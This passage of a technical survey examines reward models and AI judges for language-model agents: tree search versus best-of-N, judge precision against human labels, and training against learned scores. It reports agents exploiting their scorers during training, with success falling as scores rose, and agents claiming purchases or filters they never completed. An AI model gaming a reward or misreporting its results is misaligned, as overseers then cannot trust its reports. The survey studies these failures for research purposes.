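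### Tree search and the 90% figure

Chen, White and colleagues measured how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to be worth using. Their agent, CodeLlama 13B, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and short programs for school mathematics problems. They compared tree search with re-ranking (best-of-N with five attempts) and repeated correction (similar to Reflexion).

The experiment used a simulated scorer whose accuracy could be controlled. An oracle compared each program's result with the correct one and gave a score s between 0 and 1. The planner received s with a set probability, which was the scorer's accuracy, and 1 − s otherwise. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking and repeated correction. At 90% it improved sharply and began to beat them. Repeated correction usually matched re-ranking until the scores were perfect.

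Like ARMAP's tree search, this one keeps the highest score found after each step, which helps explain the sharp change. If a bad step leads to five failed programs and the scorer is 80% accurate, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets a high score. That chance falls to 41% at 90% accuracy and 5% at 99%. When a failed program gets a high score, the search concentrates on the bad step and rarely considers alternatives. Re-ranking makes only one choice, so its results improved steadily with accuracy.

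Even with a perfect scorer, tree search did only modestly better than re-ranking. It succeeded on 76.2% of queries on Spider, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. On Bird the figures were 29.3% and 27.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Tree search was also much slower, taking 263 to 405 seconds per question on Bird with real language models as scorers, while re-ranking took 16 to 24.

The experiments with real scorers agree with the simulation. A fine-tuned CodeLlama 13B ranked 69.7% of Spider pairs correctly when given only the text of the queries, and 88.5% when also given their execution results. Re-ranking succeeded on 70.3% of queries and tree search on 67.5% with the more accurate scorer, but both did worse than a single greedy attempt with the less accurate one.

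### Why ARMAP favoured tree search

In ARMAP's main experiment, tree search still had the highest average for three of the four agents. These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones, because the experiments differ in several ways.

Mistakes lose less reward in most of ARMAP's environments. A near miss like the 20-watt speakers still earns most of the reward in WebShop, while a database query that returns the wrong rows earns nothing. ARMAP's results fit this explanation. On Game of 24, the only pass-or-fail environment in its main experiment, the four agents together solved 47 of 400 puzzles with tree search and 41 with best-of-N, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences were larger on WebShop and ScienceWorld, which give partial credit.

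ARMAP's reward model also takes as input what happened after each action. Chen, White and colleagues found that such feedback raised their scorers' accuracy by up to 30 points. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because even with the improved scorers, tree search did no better than re-ranking on database queries.

The studies also measure computation differently. ARMAP limits only the number of trajectories, so it doesn't count the extra actions that tree search considers at each state. Considering these actions can make tree search's trajectories more varied than ten independent attempts. A fair comparison would give best-of-N enough extra attempts to use as much computation as tree search.

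ARMAP's reward model may also have been accurate enough to pass the threshold. Without knowing its accuracy on real attempts, we can't use ARMAP's results to confirm or refute the 90% figure. The partial credit and the uncounted work seem more likely explanations, since the same reward model often failed to improve Llama 70B's results on ScienceWorld by more than a point or two.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists the 90% figure as a requirement for tree search, but the figure comes from tests of one 2024 agent on two kinds of task, with random errors. How accurate the scorer must be also depends on how often the agent succeeds, as does the false-positive ceiling, so no single threshold can suit every task. Wei and colleagues recommend tree search where a reliable final check exists, as in mathematics and programming, and simpler methods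 such as re-ranking where scores are only weakly related to success or the task is short.

With newer scorers, choosing among actions at every step can work for current agents. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a language model compares several possible actions before the agent takes one. As the number of options grew from 1 to 9, success rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line. The method looks one step ahead instead of searching a full tree, so it doesn't test the threshold directly, but the results suggest that adding options need not hurt performance when the scorer is good.

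### Limiting the number of attempts

The simplest remedy is to stop the search before the score becomes misleading. Gui and colleagues tested this on the same 65 combinations of benchmark and reward model. They used half of the prompts to check whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average and, if so, to choose a limit below 32. They measured the effect on the other half. In the six combinations where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points. The average gain over all 65 was 0.9 points, because most combinations needed no limit.

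This requires some attempts with known true rewards, so it brings back part of the labelling that ARMAP is meant to avoid, though only for a test set. Ordinary pairwise accuracy was almost as good as the special measure of the top scores at predicting where a limit would help. So although a scorer can be accurate overall but wrong at the very top, as in the earlier example, that was not the usual problem in these data.

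Iyengar uses a labelled pilot more broadly, to choose the agent, the number of attempts and the acceptance threshold together. On new tasks, this method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Even without a pilot, a planner that picks at random among accepted attempts can instead stop at the first one, because later ones are no more likely to be right. On programming problems, this reduced computing by 5% to 25% without lowering success.

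### Softened and pessimistic selection

A planner can also keep making attempts but rely less on the highest score. In softened selection, it picks an attempt at random, favoring those with higher scores. Gui and colleagues tried a version that uses only the attempts' ranks, and in the six bad combinations it gained 9.2 points, the same gain as from limiting the number of attempts.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses best-of-N search with two models. A safety model first removes attempts that look unsafe, and a reward model then ranks the rest. The safety model might reject trajectories that delete files, for example. Suppose that 1% of the attempts that pass the filter are unsafe and that the reward model scores all of these above every safe attempt. With 100 attempts that pass, best-of-N returns an unsafe one 63% of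 the time. With 500, it does so 99% of the time, even though 99% of the attempts that pass the filter are safe.

Their remedy, pessimistic sampling, limits how far the final choice can move away from a random choice among the accepted attempts. It restricts scores to a fixed range and gives an attempt with score r a weight of

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the weights average 1. If κ is the unsafe share of accepted attempts and R is the width of the score range, the chance of choosing an unsafe one is at most

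κ + √(κ(1 − κ)R/β)

With κ = 1% and R = β, this is 11%, regardless of the number of attempts.

By the same argument, this caution also limits how much a good score can help. If 20% of the accepted attempts succeed, the same setting keeps the success rate at or below 60%, even with a perfect reward model. Pessimistic sampling also can't remove the unsafe attempts that the filter let through. The theory covers choosing among independent, complete trajectories, so it applies to best-of-N but not to beam search or Monte Carlo tree search.

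In related theory from *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), best-of-N may stop improving because the original model rarely produces good answers. Softer selection can't fix this by itself, since a planner can only choose from what the agent produces.

### Combining several reward models

If large errors are specific to one reward model, other reward models can expose them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

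Suppose the five models score one speaker purchase at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and another at 3.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The second has the higher mean, 1.1 against 1.0, because one model greatly overrates it. The first has the higher minimum, 0.9 against 0.5, and the higher mean minus half the variance, 1.00 against 0.65.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a large reward model to provide the true reward and up to 12,500 attempts. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true reward of best-of-N by about 30% with clean training labels, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, using the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or penalising variance did not.

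Adding an ensemble like this to ARMAP would take fairly modest resources, since the five reward models could be adapters on one base model. Pairwise training leaves an arbitrary offset in each model's scores for each instruction, so taking the minimum across models could just pick out the model with the lowest offset. Subtracting each model's average score over all the attempts at an instruction before taking the minimum would fix this.

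Ensembles don't help with mistakes that all the models share. If ARMAP's training data favours attempts that stop too early, five models trained on it will probably all favour them too. Iyengar found shared mistakes even among eight different language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority vote of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by only 2.6%, so t/f fell slightly and the extra judgements didn't help. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine judgements raised success by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

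Agrawal and colleagues instead reduce false positives by training step scorers for mathematics on pairs of right and wrong steps that follow the same partial solution. Many of the wrong steps come from later in the solution, so they are relevant but premature. On one benchmark, this training cut the share of wrong steps that the scorer accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. Unlike limiting attempts or choosing more cautiously, lowering the false-positive rate raises the highest accuracy that best-of-N can reach, provided the scorer doesn't also reject many more correct attempts.

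## How often automatic scores agree with human verdicts

A scorer's false-positive rate limits what best-of-N can achieve, and measuring that rate requires knowing which attempts failed. ARMAP avoids human labels in training, but checking how often a score is right requires verdicts from a source that people trust more than the score. A programmed checker can provide these verdicts on WebShop. Most tasks on live websites and ordinary computers have no checker, so researchers ask people to review the attempts and judge whether they succeeded. Testing usually takes between a few hundred and 2,000 verdicts, far fewer than training does.

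Nearly all of these studies test prompted judges. A few include a trained reward model, but none includes ARMAP's.

### Agreement, precision and recall

Each yes-or-no verdict is a true positive (an accepted success), a false positive (an accepted failure), a true negative (a rejected failure) or a false negative (a rejected success). The usual measures are:

- **Accuracy**, or the **agreement rate**: the share of all verdicts that match the human ones.
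- **Precision**: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of accepted attempts that succeeded.
- **Recall**: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of successes that the scorer accepts.

The same agreement rate can go with very different precision. Suppose a scorer accepts 85% of successes and 15% of failures.

| Share of attempts that succeed (%) | Agreement (%) | Precision (%) |
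|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 85 |
| 30 | 85 | 71 |
| 10 | 85 | 39 |

In the last row, the scorer accepts 85 of the 100 successes and 135 of the 900 failures, so only 85 of the 220 attempts it accepts are real successes. A rule that rejected every attempt would agree with people 90% of the time, even though it would never identify a success.

Precision matters most for best-of-N, because in the simple accept-or-reject model, the success rate of the chosen attempts can't exceed the evaluator's precision on the agent's ordinary attempts. However, in a preliminary study, Pan and colleagues found that false negatives did more harm than false positives with Reflexion, because an agent that had to retry a task it had already completed nearly always failed the second time.

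High agreement can be misleading when most attempts fail. In early results, the best judge matched WebArena's tests on 82.1% of tasks, but the agent passed only 15.6% of those tests, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have matched 84.4%. The results were more encouraging on 120 Android tasks, where the three main judges agreed with human verdicts 89.8% to 92.9% of the time on attempts by three agents and human demonstrators. The judge with the lowest agreement of the three on WebArena had the highest on Android, so a ranking of judges on one kind of task may not hold on another. People also rejected about 36% of the human demonstrations they checked.

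### AgentRewardBench and the errors of checkers

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested judges on a much wider range of web tasks. Four language models attempted tasks from five benchmarks, including WebArena, its visual counterpart, and two sets of office tasks. Six experts on web agents labelled the 1,302 trajectories for success, side effects and pointless repetition. On one subset, a second expert agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

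None of the 12 prompted judges reached 70% precision. These are some of the results, in percent. "Page text" means a text outline of the final page's contents.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own checkers | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o, page text | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o, final screenshot | 68.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page text | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, summary of page changes | 52.5 | 82.4 |

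The checkers missed 44% of the successes. An evaluator's reported success rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall ÷ precision. This ratio is 0.67 for the checkers, so they report a third too few successes, and 1.19 for the best judge, which reports about a fifth too many. On WebArena, for example, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to experts, 25.6% according to the checkers and 50.0% according to the judge. The checkers also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o there, whereas the experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher.

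Some checkers are too literal. In one WebArena task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, and the checker rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. Some of the disagreements between Pan and colleagues' judges and WebArena's tests were therefore probably errors in the tests. The same problem could affect OmniGUIRewardBench, the benchmark for reward models in *OS-Themis* (2026), because programmed rules generated the labels for all 1,409 of its trajectories.

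Checkers for desktop tasks also err mostly by rejecting successes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examines one set of runs on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks scored by scripts. Annotators reviewed every trajectory the scripts had accepted and found no failures. Among the rejected trajectories, two annotators found 37 and 35 successes, agreeing on 34. In one, the agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script looked only at column C. This kind of error is milder when training a reward model on checker labels, since it wastes good examples instead of teaching the model to accept bad ones.

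It can be difficult to tell why a checker recorded a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit that separates real agent failures from checker errors and broken tasks. Two language models independently labelled 150 trajectories. They disagreed about the verdict or the category on 74, all of which people had to review.

The prompted judges in AgentRewardBench made the opposite mistake of counting failures as successes, often because they believed the agent. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent added the cereal to the cart but never bought it, and the judge wrote that it had completed the purchase. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim. GPT-4o mini's precision as a judge was 64.5% with the final screenshot and still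 60.7% with only the agent's reasoning and actions, which suggests that the judges relied heavily on the agent's account.

### WebJudge and long attempts

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, ran six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites, a benchmark called Online-Mind2Web. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. They also built WebJudge, a prompted judge that works in three steps:

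1. A model lists the key requirements in the instruction.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the ones that pass a threshold.
3. It reaches a verdict from the requirements, the screenshots it kept and the list of actions.

WebJudge, using OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts. It ignores the agent's final answer, since agents often claim things that never happened. With the same model, Pan and colleagues' method, which uses only the last screenshot, agreed on 79.5%. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge, which uses all the screenshots and the final answer, agreed on 78.7%.

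The WebVoyager judge originally agreed with people 85.3% of the time, but that was on WebVoyager's own benchmark, which is much easier than the one from Xue and colleagues. They wrote a simple agent that searches Google and opens a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of their own.

Xue and colleagues report each agent's success rate as judged by people and by WebJudge, and how often the two agree. These three numbers determine WebJudge's precision and recall, because the share of attempts that are true positives is (human rate + WebJudge's rate + agreement − 100%) ÷ 2. The table applies this formula to a weak agent and a strong one.

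| Model giving the verdict | Agent | Human success rate (%) | Agreement (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SeeAct | 30.7 | 86.7 | 72 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | Operator | 61.3 | 81.8 | 80 | 94 |
| o4-mini | SeeAct | 30.7 | 85.3 | 77 | 75 |
| o4-mini | Operator | 61.3 | 83.7 | 89 | 84 |

GPT-4o and o4-mini both agree with people less often on Operator's attempts than on SeeAct's, but their precision is higher on Operator's because Operator succeeds twice as often. On SeeAct's attempts, the two models agree with people about equally often, but GPT-4o accepts more failures and o4-mini rejects more successes.

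*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a later study of agents that use graphical interfaces, shows a similar gap between measures. A judge based on WebJudge agreed with experts 90.0% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.4%. These figures imply that the judge correctly accepted only about 17 successes for every 10 mistakes it made.

Operator's attempts often exceed 100 screenshots, and on the longer ones agreement with human verdicts fell sharply for both the last-screenshot judge and the WebVoyager judge. The last-screenshot judge was not shown the middle of the attempt, while the WebVoyager judge received too many images to use well. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at around 80 actions. However, length may not fully explain the decline. Operator's failed attempts had nearly twice as many steps as its successful ones, so the long attempts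 were mostly failures, and a judge that tends to accept failures would do worse on them at any length.

### What the judge can read

Screenshots often omit information a judge needs. If an agent filters speakers by price and scrolls down, the price limit disappears from view, but the browser's request to the site still contains it. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced NavEval, a prompted judge that uses these requests along with the page addresses, the actions and the last screenshot. Simple rules first discard requests to unrelated sites and remove random fields.

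The comparison with earlier judges uses the paper's own benchmark, which covers 800 websites. The table shows each judge's percentage agreement with human verdicts, averaged over three agents (SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use).

| Judge and main evidence | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot and actions | 67.8 | 71.7 | 77.1 |
| WebVoyager: all screenshots, final answer | 66.0 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
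| WebJudge: selected screenshots, actions | 71.7 | 76.7 | 81.2 |
| NavEval: last screenshot, actions, addresses, requests | 86.4 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

Every method did better with a stronger model, but the evidence a method used mattered more. NavEval with GPT-4o beat WebJudge with Claude. Across five agents, NavEval's average agreement with human verdicts was 91.2%, and 87.8% without the filtering rules, so most of its advantage came from the requests rather than the filtering.

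Successes are rare on this benchmark, however, so many of the successes an evaluator reports can be false positives even when it agrees with people 92% of the time. People judged that SeeAct succeeded on 9.2% of tasks without an operating manual and 17.1% with one. An evaluator that marked every attempt as a failure would therefore agree with them 91% or 83% of the time. NavEval's agreement for SeeAct was 92.2%, but Dong and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the two conditions. If 92.2% applies to both, NavEval's precision was about 56% without the manual and 75% with it.

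On Online-Mind2Web, NavEval averaged 97.0% agreement for the same three agents, compared with about 87% for the best versions of WebJudge. These agents succeeded about 30% of the time in the original study. At that rate, 97.0% agreement means precision was at least 91%, even if every mistake was a false positive. That is an excellent result, but the comparison with WebJudge is inexact. The other judges' figures are identical to those published by Xue and colleagues, who judged the agents' attempts from screenshots and actions. Dong and colleagues probably had to run the agents again to record the requests, so the two figures probably come from different attempts. NavEval also used a newer model.

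Showing a judge more screenshots helps only if the model can use them. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave prompted judges either the last screenshot or all the screenshots from attempts at OSWorld's desktop tasks. Seeing all of them raised GPT-4o's precision from 46.3% to 74.6%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, from 37.3% to 20.0%. Those labels came from OSWorld's scripts. Against AgentRewardBench's human labels, precision also rose for GPT-4o, from 68.1% to 72.1%, and fell for the small model, from 64.1% to 25.4%.

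In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) handle long records by checking each condition separately. A model writes the criteria before it reads the attempt, because otherwise it tends to invent criteria that suit what the agent did. The judge then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. For the speaker purchase, it could look for the wattage on one page and the price on another. A separate pass looks for side effects nobody asked for, such as an added warranty.

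Rosset and colleagues' judge accepted between 1% and 8% of failures, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for the WebVoyager judge. They attribute about half of their improvement in agreement to better criteria. The standard version of their judge runs on GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those used in the standard versions of the other two, so the gap may not come entirely from the design.

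*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) includes test attempts that look right in the screenshots but leave the computer in the wrong state. A judge can catch these failures only by inspecting files or settings.

### Trained reward models on the same attempts

Two trained models often appear beside prompted judges in these comparisons, but only one is a reward model. Xue and colleagues trained the other, WebJudge-7B, to describe and select screenshots for a prompted model, which gives the verdict. This setup agreed with human verdicts 87.0% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the fully prompted o4-mini version. The result shows that a small trained model can do the selection, but not that it can judge success.

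SEAgent's World State Model gives its own verdicts. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on GPT-4o's judgements of 860 attempts at 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, keeping only judgements that matched OSWorld's checkers. On AgentRewardBench, the model's precision was 71.6%, close to GPT-4o's 72.1% with the same screenshots. This looked like strong evidence that a small trained scorer could match a large prompted judge.

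*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) reports a less favourable result. The team collected 272 attempts at OSWorld tasks from seven agents, 139 successful and 133 not, and had people label each one. These are the results with SEAgent's own prompt, in percent.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World State Model, 7B (trained) | 70.0 | 20.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (prompted) | 63.1 | 50.4 | 59.6 |
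| Qwen2.5-VL 32B (prompted) | 80.0 | 69.1 | 75.4 |
| GLM-4.5V 106B (prompted) | 82.9 | 77.0 | 80.1 |

Training raised precision by 7 points but more than halved recall, so the trained model rejected four out of five successes. Sun, Liu and colleagues reported precision but not recall, which may be why the problem did not show in their results. The Youtu-Agent Team blame the narrow training data. The model still has some use for best-of-N, because its ratio of accepted successes to accepted failures is slightly better than the untrained version's, but a planner would need many more attempts to find one the model accepts.

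Broader training data may fix this. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on about 100,000 judgements that needed no new human labels. On the hardest part of their human-labelled benchmark, these models came closest to the accuracy of the best prompted judges and cost 30 to 60 times less to run. This is the best evidence so far that training without new human labels can produce a scorer that agrees with people.

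### Verdicts on single steps

The Youtu-Agent Team also had people label 346 individual steps. The best single judge was right about 67.9% of them, compared with 52.6% for calling every step good. Its accuracy was this low partly because the team chose good steps that weren't obvious and bad steps that looked reasonable. In Pan and colleagues' study, annotators agreed with the judge on 43 of 50 randomly chosen steps from iPhone tasks.

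The judges were more lenient when they saw the attempt only up to the step being judged, which is all that is available during beam search. In this setting, GLM-4.5V accepted 89.0% of the good steps with 64.0% precision. With a different prompt and the whole attempt, it accepted 66.1% with 69.5% precision.

For whole attempts, the team's best remedy was to give a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt agreed. This method raised precision to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the attempts it rejected were real failures. However, it gave a verdict on only about 65% of attempts.

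### Newer judges and the limits of human labels

OSReward contains 1,019 attempts at web, phone and desktop tasks, some of them 100 steps long. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. In mid-2026, Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 automatic judges on it. The best judges did well on the full set, but on 284 hard cases none reached 70% accuracy, and the average was 52%. The typical mistake was still to accept a failed attempt in which the agent declared success.

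*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports much better results. Without knowing its judge's scores, annotators checked 480 attempts the judge had accepted and 480 it had rejected. They considered 475 of the accepted attempts full successes and the other five partial successes, but they also considered 25 of the rejected attempts full successes. Agreement was 97.0% after the sample was reweighted to match the judge's actual acceptance rate.

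The two results are compatible, because OSReward's hard cases come mostly from attempts on which the human annotators disagreed. Human verdicts are also imperfect. The two experts in AgentRewardBench agreed 89.3% of the time. If they made independent mistakes equally often, each was right about 94% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with one expert's labels only about 94% of the time. On the benchmark in *SeekJudge* (2026), a human expert had an F1 score of 82.2%.

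Human verdicts also depend on the definition of success, which differs between studies. Sun, Cheng and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the environment. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and accept a table booking made through a different website unless the user had insisted on a particular site. A judge can lose several points of agreement just by applying another study's definition.

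### Attempts that a planner would choose

All of these benchmarks use attempts that agents produced in the ordinary way. Researchers balanced the attempts by outcome, task or difficulty, but did not select them for high scores. Because a planner picks the attempts with high scores, the scorer's worst overestimates are much more common among its picks than in these benchmarks.

A few hundred labelled attempts can easily miss such errors. If 1% of failures got the highest possible score, CUARewardBench's 133 failures would include one or two such cases on average, which would barely change its precision figures. But a planner that makes 100 attempts with an agent that fails 80% of the time would have a 55% chance of getting at least one, and might then choose it over a real success.

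Another limitation is that the benchmarks test whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects single attempts, whereas best-of-N needs a ranking of many attempts by the same agent. The benchmarks usually include only a few attempts at each instruction, often by different agents. A judge's benchmark score may therefore not predict how well it ranks, because a judge with 90% precision may give every attempt the same verdict, and one with a poorly placed threshold may still rank them perfectly.

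A more direct test would be to run the planner first, then have people label the attempts it chose and a random sample of those it rejected. This would take only one or two human verdicts per instruction. Repeating it with 1, 10 and 100 attempts would show whether the score becomes less reliable as the planner has more attempts to choose from.

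## Documented failures, training against the score, and repairs

Chen and colleagues describe three mistakes by ARMAP's reward model, two on WebShop and one on ScienceWorld. They call the first kind the most common but don't count how often each occurs. The way they built their training pairs suggests a likely cause for each.

### An ingredient, a window shade and two animals

In the first case, the instruction had several conditions, and the reward model focused on price and size but missed a detail about fluoride in the product description. Two purchases that matched on price and size but differed in fluoride would have taught it to use that detail. ARMAP's method probably produces few such pairs, because it creates failures by changing actions, and a different search or click often leads to a product that differs in several ways. If the two products also differ in price, the model can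 rank them by price alone, so the loss does little to train it on fluoride. Even in the speaker pair, the better of the printed examples, the fault is easy to find because "20W" appears in the product's title.

In the second case, an agent had to buy a blackout shade and failed to select both the colour and the size. The reward model gave more weight to colour. Chen and colleagues count this as a mistake because size usually matters more in everyday life. WebShop's formula counts each option equally, so the mistake doesn't lower the score. The reward model couldn't have learned the difference from ARMAP's pairs because each one contrasts a supposed success with a failure. It would have needed pairs of failures, one with the wrong colour and one with the wrong size, and a person or another model to decide which was worse.

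The third task was to focus on the animal with the longest lifespan, then the one with the shortest. The reward model couldn't judge the lifespans of dragonflies and chipmunks. Pairs that differed only in the chosen animal would have helped, but rewriting the instruction to fit the attempt can remove the need for such knowledge. The instruction in the jug example specifies a non-living thing and then names the jug, so the reward model never has to determine whether a jug is alive. An attempt that focused on a chipmunk could likewise get an instruction that names the chipmunk. A few thousand pairs couldn't cover many such facts anyway, so most of the knowledge has to come from the underlying model, which has only 3 billion parameters.

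### From choosing attempts to training the agent

A flawed score may lead a planner to choose the wrong attempt, but the agent still behaves as before. Reinforcement learning makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely, so over many rounds the agent produces more behavior that scores higher than it should.

Under the usual penalty for moving away from the original agent, the best policy in theory produces each attempt with a probability proportional to

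original probability × exp(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 20% of an agent's attempts are successes that score 2, 79% are failures that score 0, and 1% are failures that the reward model mistakenly scores 5.

| Method | Ordinary failures (%) | Successes (%) | Overrated failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| Best-of-10 | 9 | 81 | 10 |
| Training, β = 1 | 21 | 39 | 40 |
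| Training, β = 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 95 |

Training with the stronger penalty doubles the success rate, while training with the weaker one makes nearly every attempt a failure that the reward model overrates, even though the average score is higher. Real training usually stops well short of this theoretical optimum but moves in the same direction. It also leads the agent to behave in ways missing from the reward model's training data, where new errors are likely.

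ARMAP's pairwise loss leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores for each instruction, but this weakness matters less when agents are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as many are. GRPO compares several attempts at the same instruction and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the offset cancels out.

### Rising scores and falling success

Xi and colleagues used AgentPRM to train a 3-billion-parameter agent on BabyAI and TextCraft. They report that training with the other reward models was less stable or improved the agent more slowly. The evidence is fairly weak because it consists of curves for one agent in two environments. Their reward models also learned from the environments' own rewards, and training the agent directly on those rewards would have been a more demanding comparison.

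Choudhury documents a case on ALFWorld in which an agent exploited its scorer. The scorer, trained on 10,000 attempts, at first helped the agent improve. After 400 training steps, however, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its average score on validation tasks kept rising.

Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping that their scores would diverge once the agent began to exploit one of them. Instead, all the scores rose together, so the ensemble did not reveal the exploitation, although ensembles had reduced overoptimisation in Coste and colleagues' best-of-N experiments. Training a new scorer on attempts from the updated agent did allow further progress. Choudhury considers it an open problem to detect overoptimisation reliably without measuring true success.

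### SEAgent: learning unfamiliar software

Sun and colleagues used their World State Model to train SEAgent, which operates desktop software, starting from UI-TARS 7B, an open agent that works from screenshots. A language model wrote practice tasks for each application, about 150 in the first round. The agent attempted them, and the World State Model marked each step as correct or wrong. Training then rewarded the agent for actions close to the correct ones, such as a click near the same spot, and penalised it for actions marked wrong. They ran three rounds, each with harder tasks than the last.

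Training a separate agent for each of five applications raised the average success rate from 11.3% to 32.2%. A single agent reached 34.5% after imitating 3,500 of these specialists' successful attempts and then training on all five applications. OSWorld's scripts measured these results, so the gain can't come from a lenient judge. The judge learned only from attempts in Chrome, which was not one of the five applications.

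The quality of the judge made a large difference. On the code editor VS Code, the starting agent succeeded 13.0% of the time. GRPO raised this to 34.8% when the World State Model judged the attempts, but the agent reached only 11.6% when an untrained 72-billion-parameter model judged them. Given every screenshot, the larger model had a precision of 26.8% on OSWorld attempts, compared with 73.9% for the World State Model. Step labels probably helped too. Two earlier training methods that used only the World State Model's verdict on the whole attempt each averaged 21.8% over the five applications, although they also differed from SEAgent in other ways.

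SEAgent's design may have limited exploitation of the judge. Within each round, the agent learned from attempts the judge had already labelled, so it couldn't keep adjusting its behaviour to the judge's latest verdict. Sun and colleagues still list dependence on the judge as a limitation, because the agent gets no reward from the real environment.

### Two coding scorers that seemed equally good

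Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that a reward model that is good at choosing among an agent's attempts can still fail as a reward for training. Their reward models read the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a bug and predict whether the fix is correct. The labels used to train them come from running software tests. When used to choose the best of N attempts, two early versions improved results by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, but the second caused training to collapse.

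Shum and colleagues explain the gap with two other measures. One is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The other is calibration, which is how closely scores match actual success rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 succeed. The second version's AUC was 0.095 lower, and its calibration error was about three times as large.

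This makes sense because best-of-N uses only the top score, while training uses the scores of all the attempts. A scorer that often ranks one good fix first can still give many other good fixes low scores and many bad ones high scores. But the comparison involves only two models, and the first was better at both ranking and calibration, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

The final model, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It raised the success rate of the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% with one attempt to 74.6% with best-of-32. For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added its score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests:

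- 1 + score if the fix passes the tests
- 0 + score if the agent finishes but the fix fails
- −0.5 + score if the agent doesn't finish

A fix that fails the tests can therefore never receive a higher reward than one that passes, however much SWE-RM overrates it. The learned score mainly ranks passing fixes by quality and failing ones by how close they came to succeeding. This helps when every attempt at a bug fails, because the tests alone would give all the attempts the same reward.

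The combined reward produced a 54.8% success rate on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The difference is only 15 of the 500 tasks, but the combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
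| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests. The poorly calibrated model was far worse on every benchmark, even though it was comparable to SWE-RM at choosing attempts.

### SeekJudge and programmed rewards

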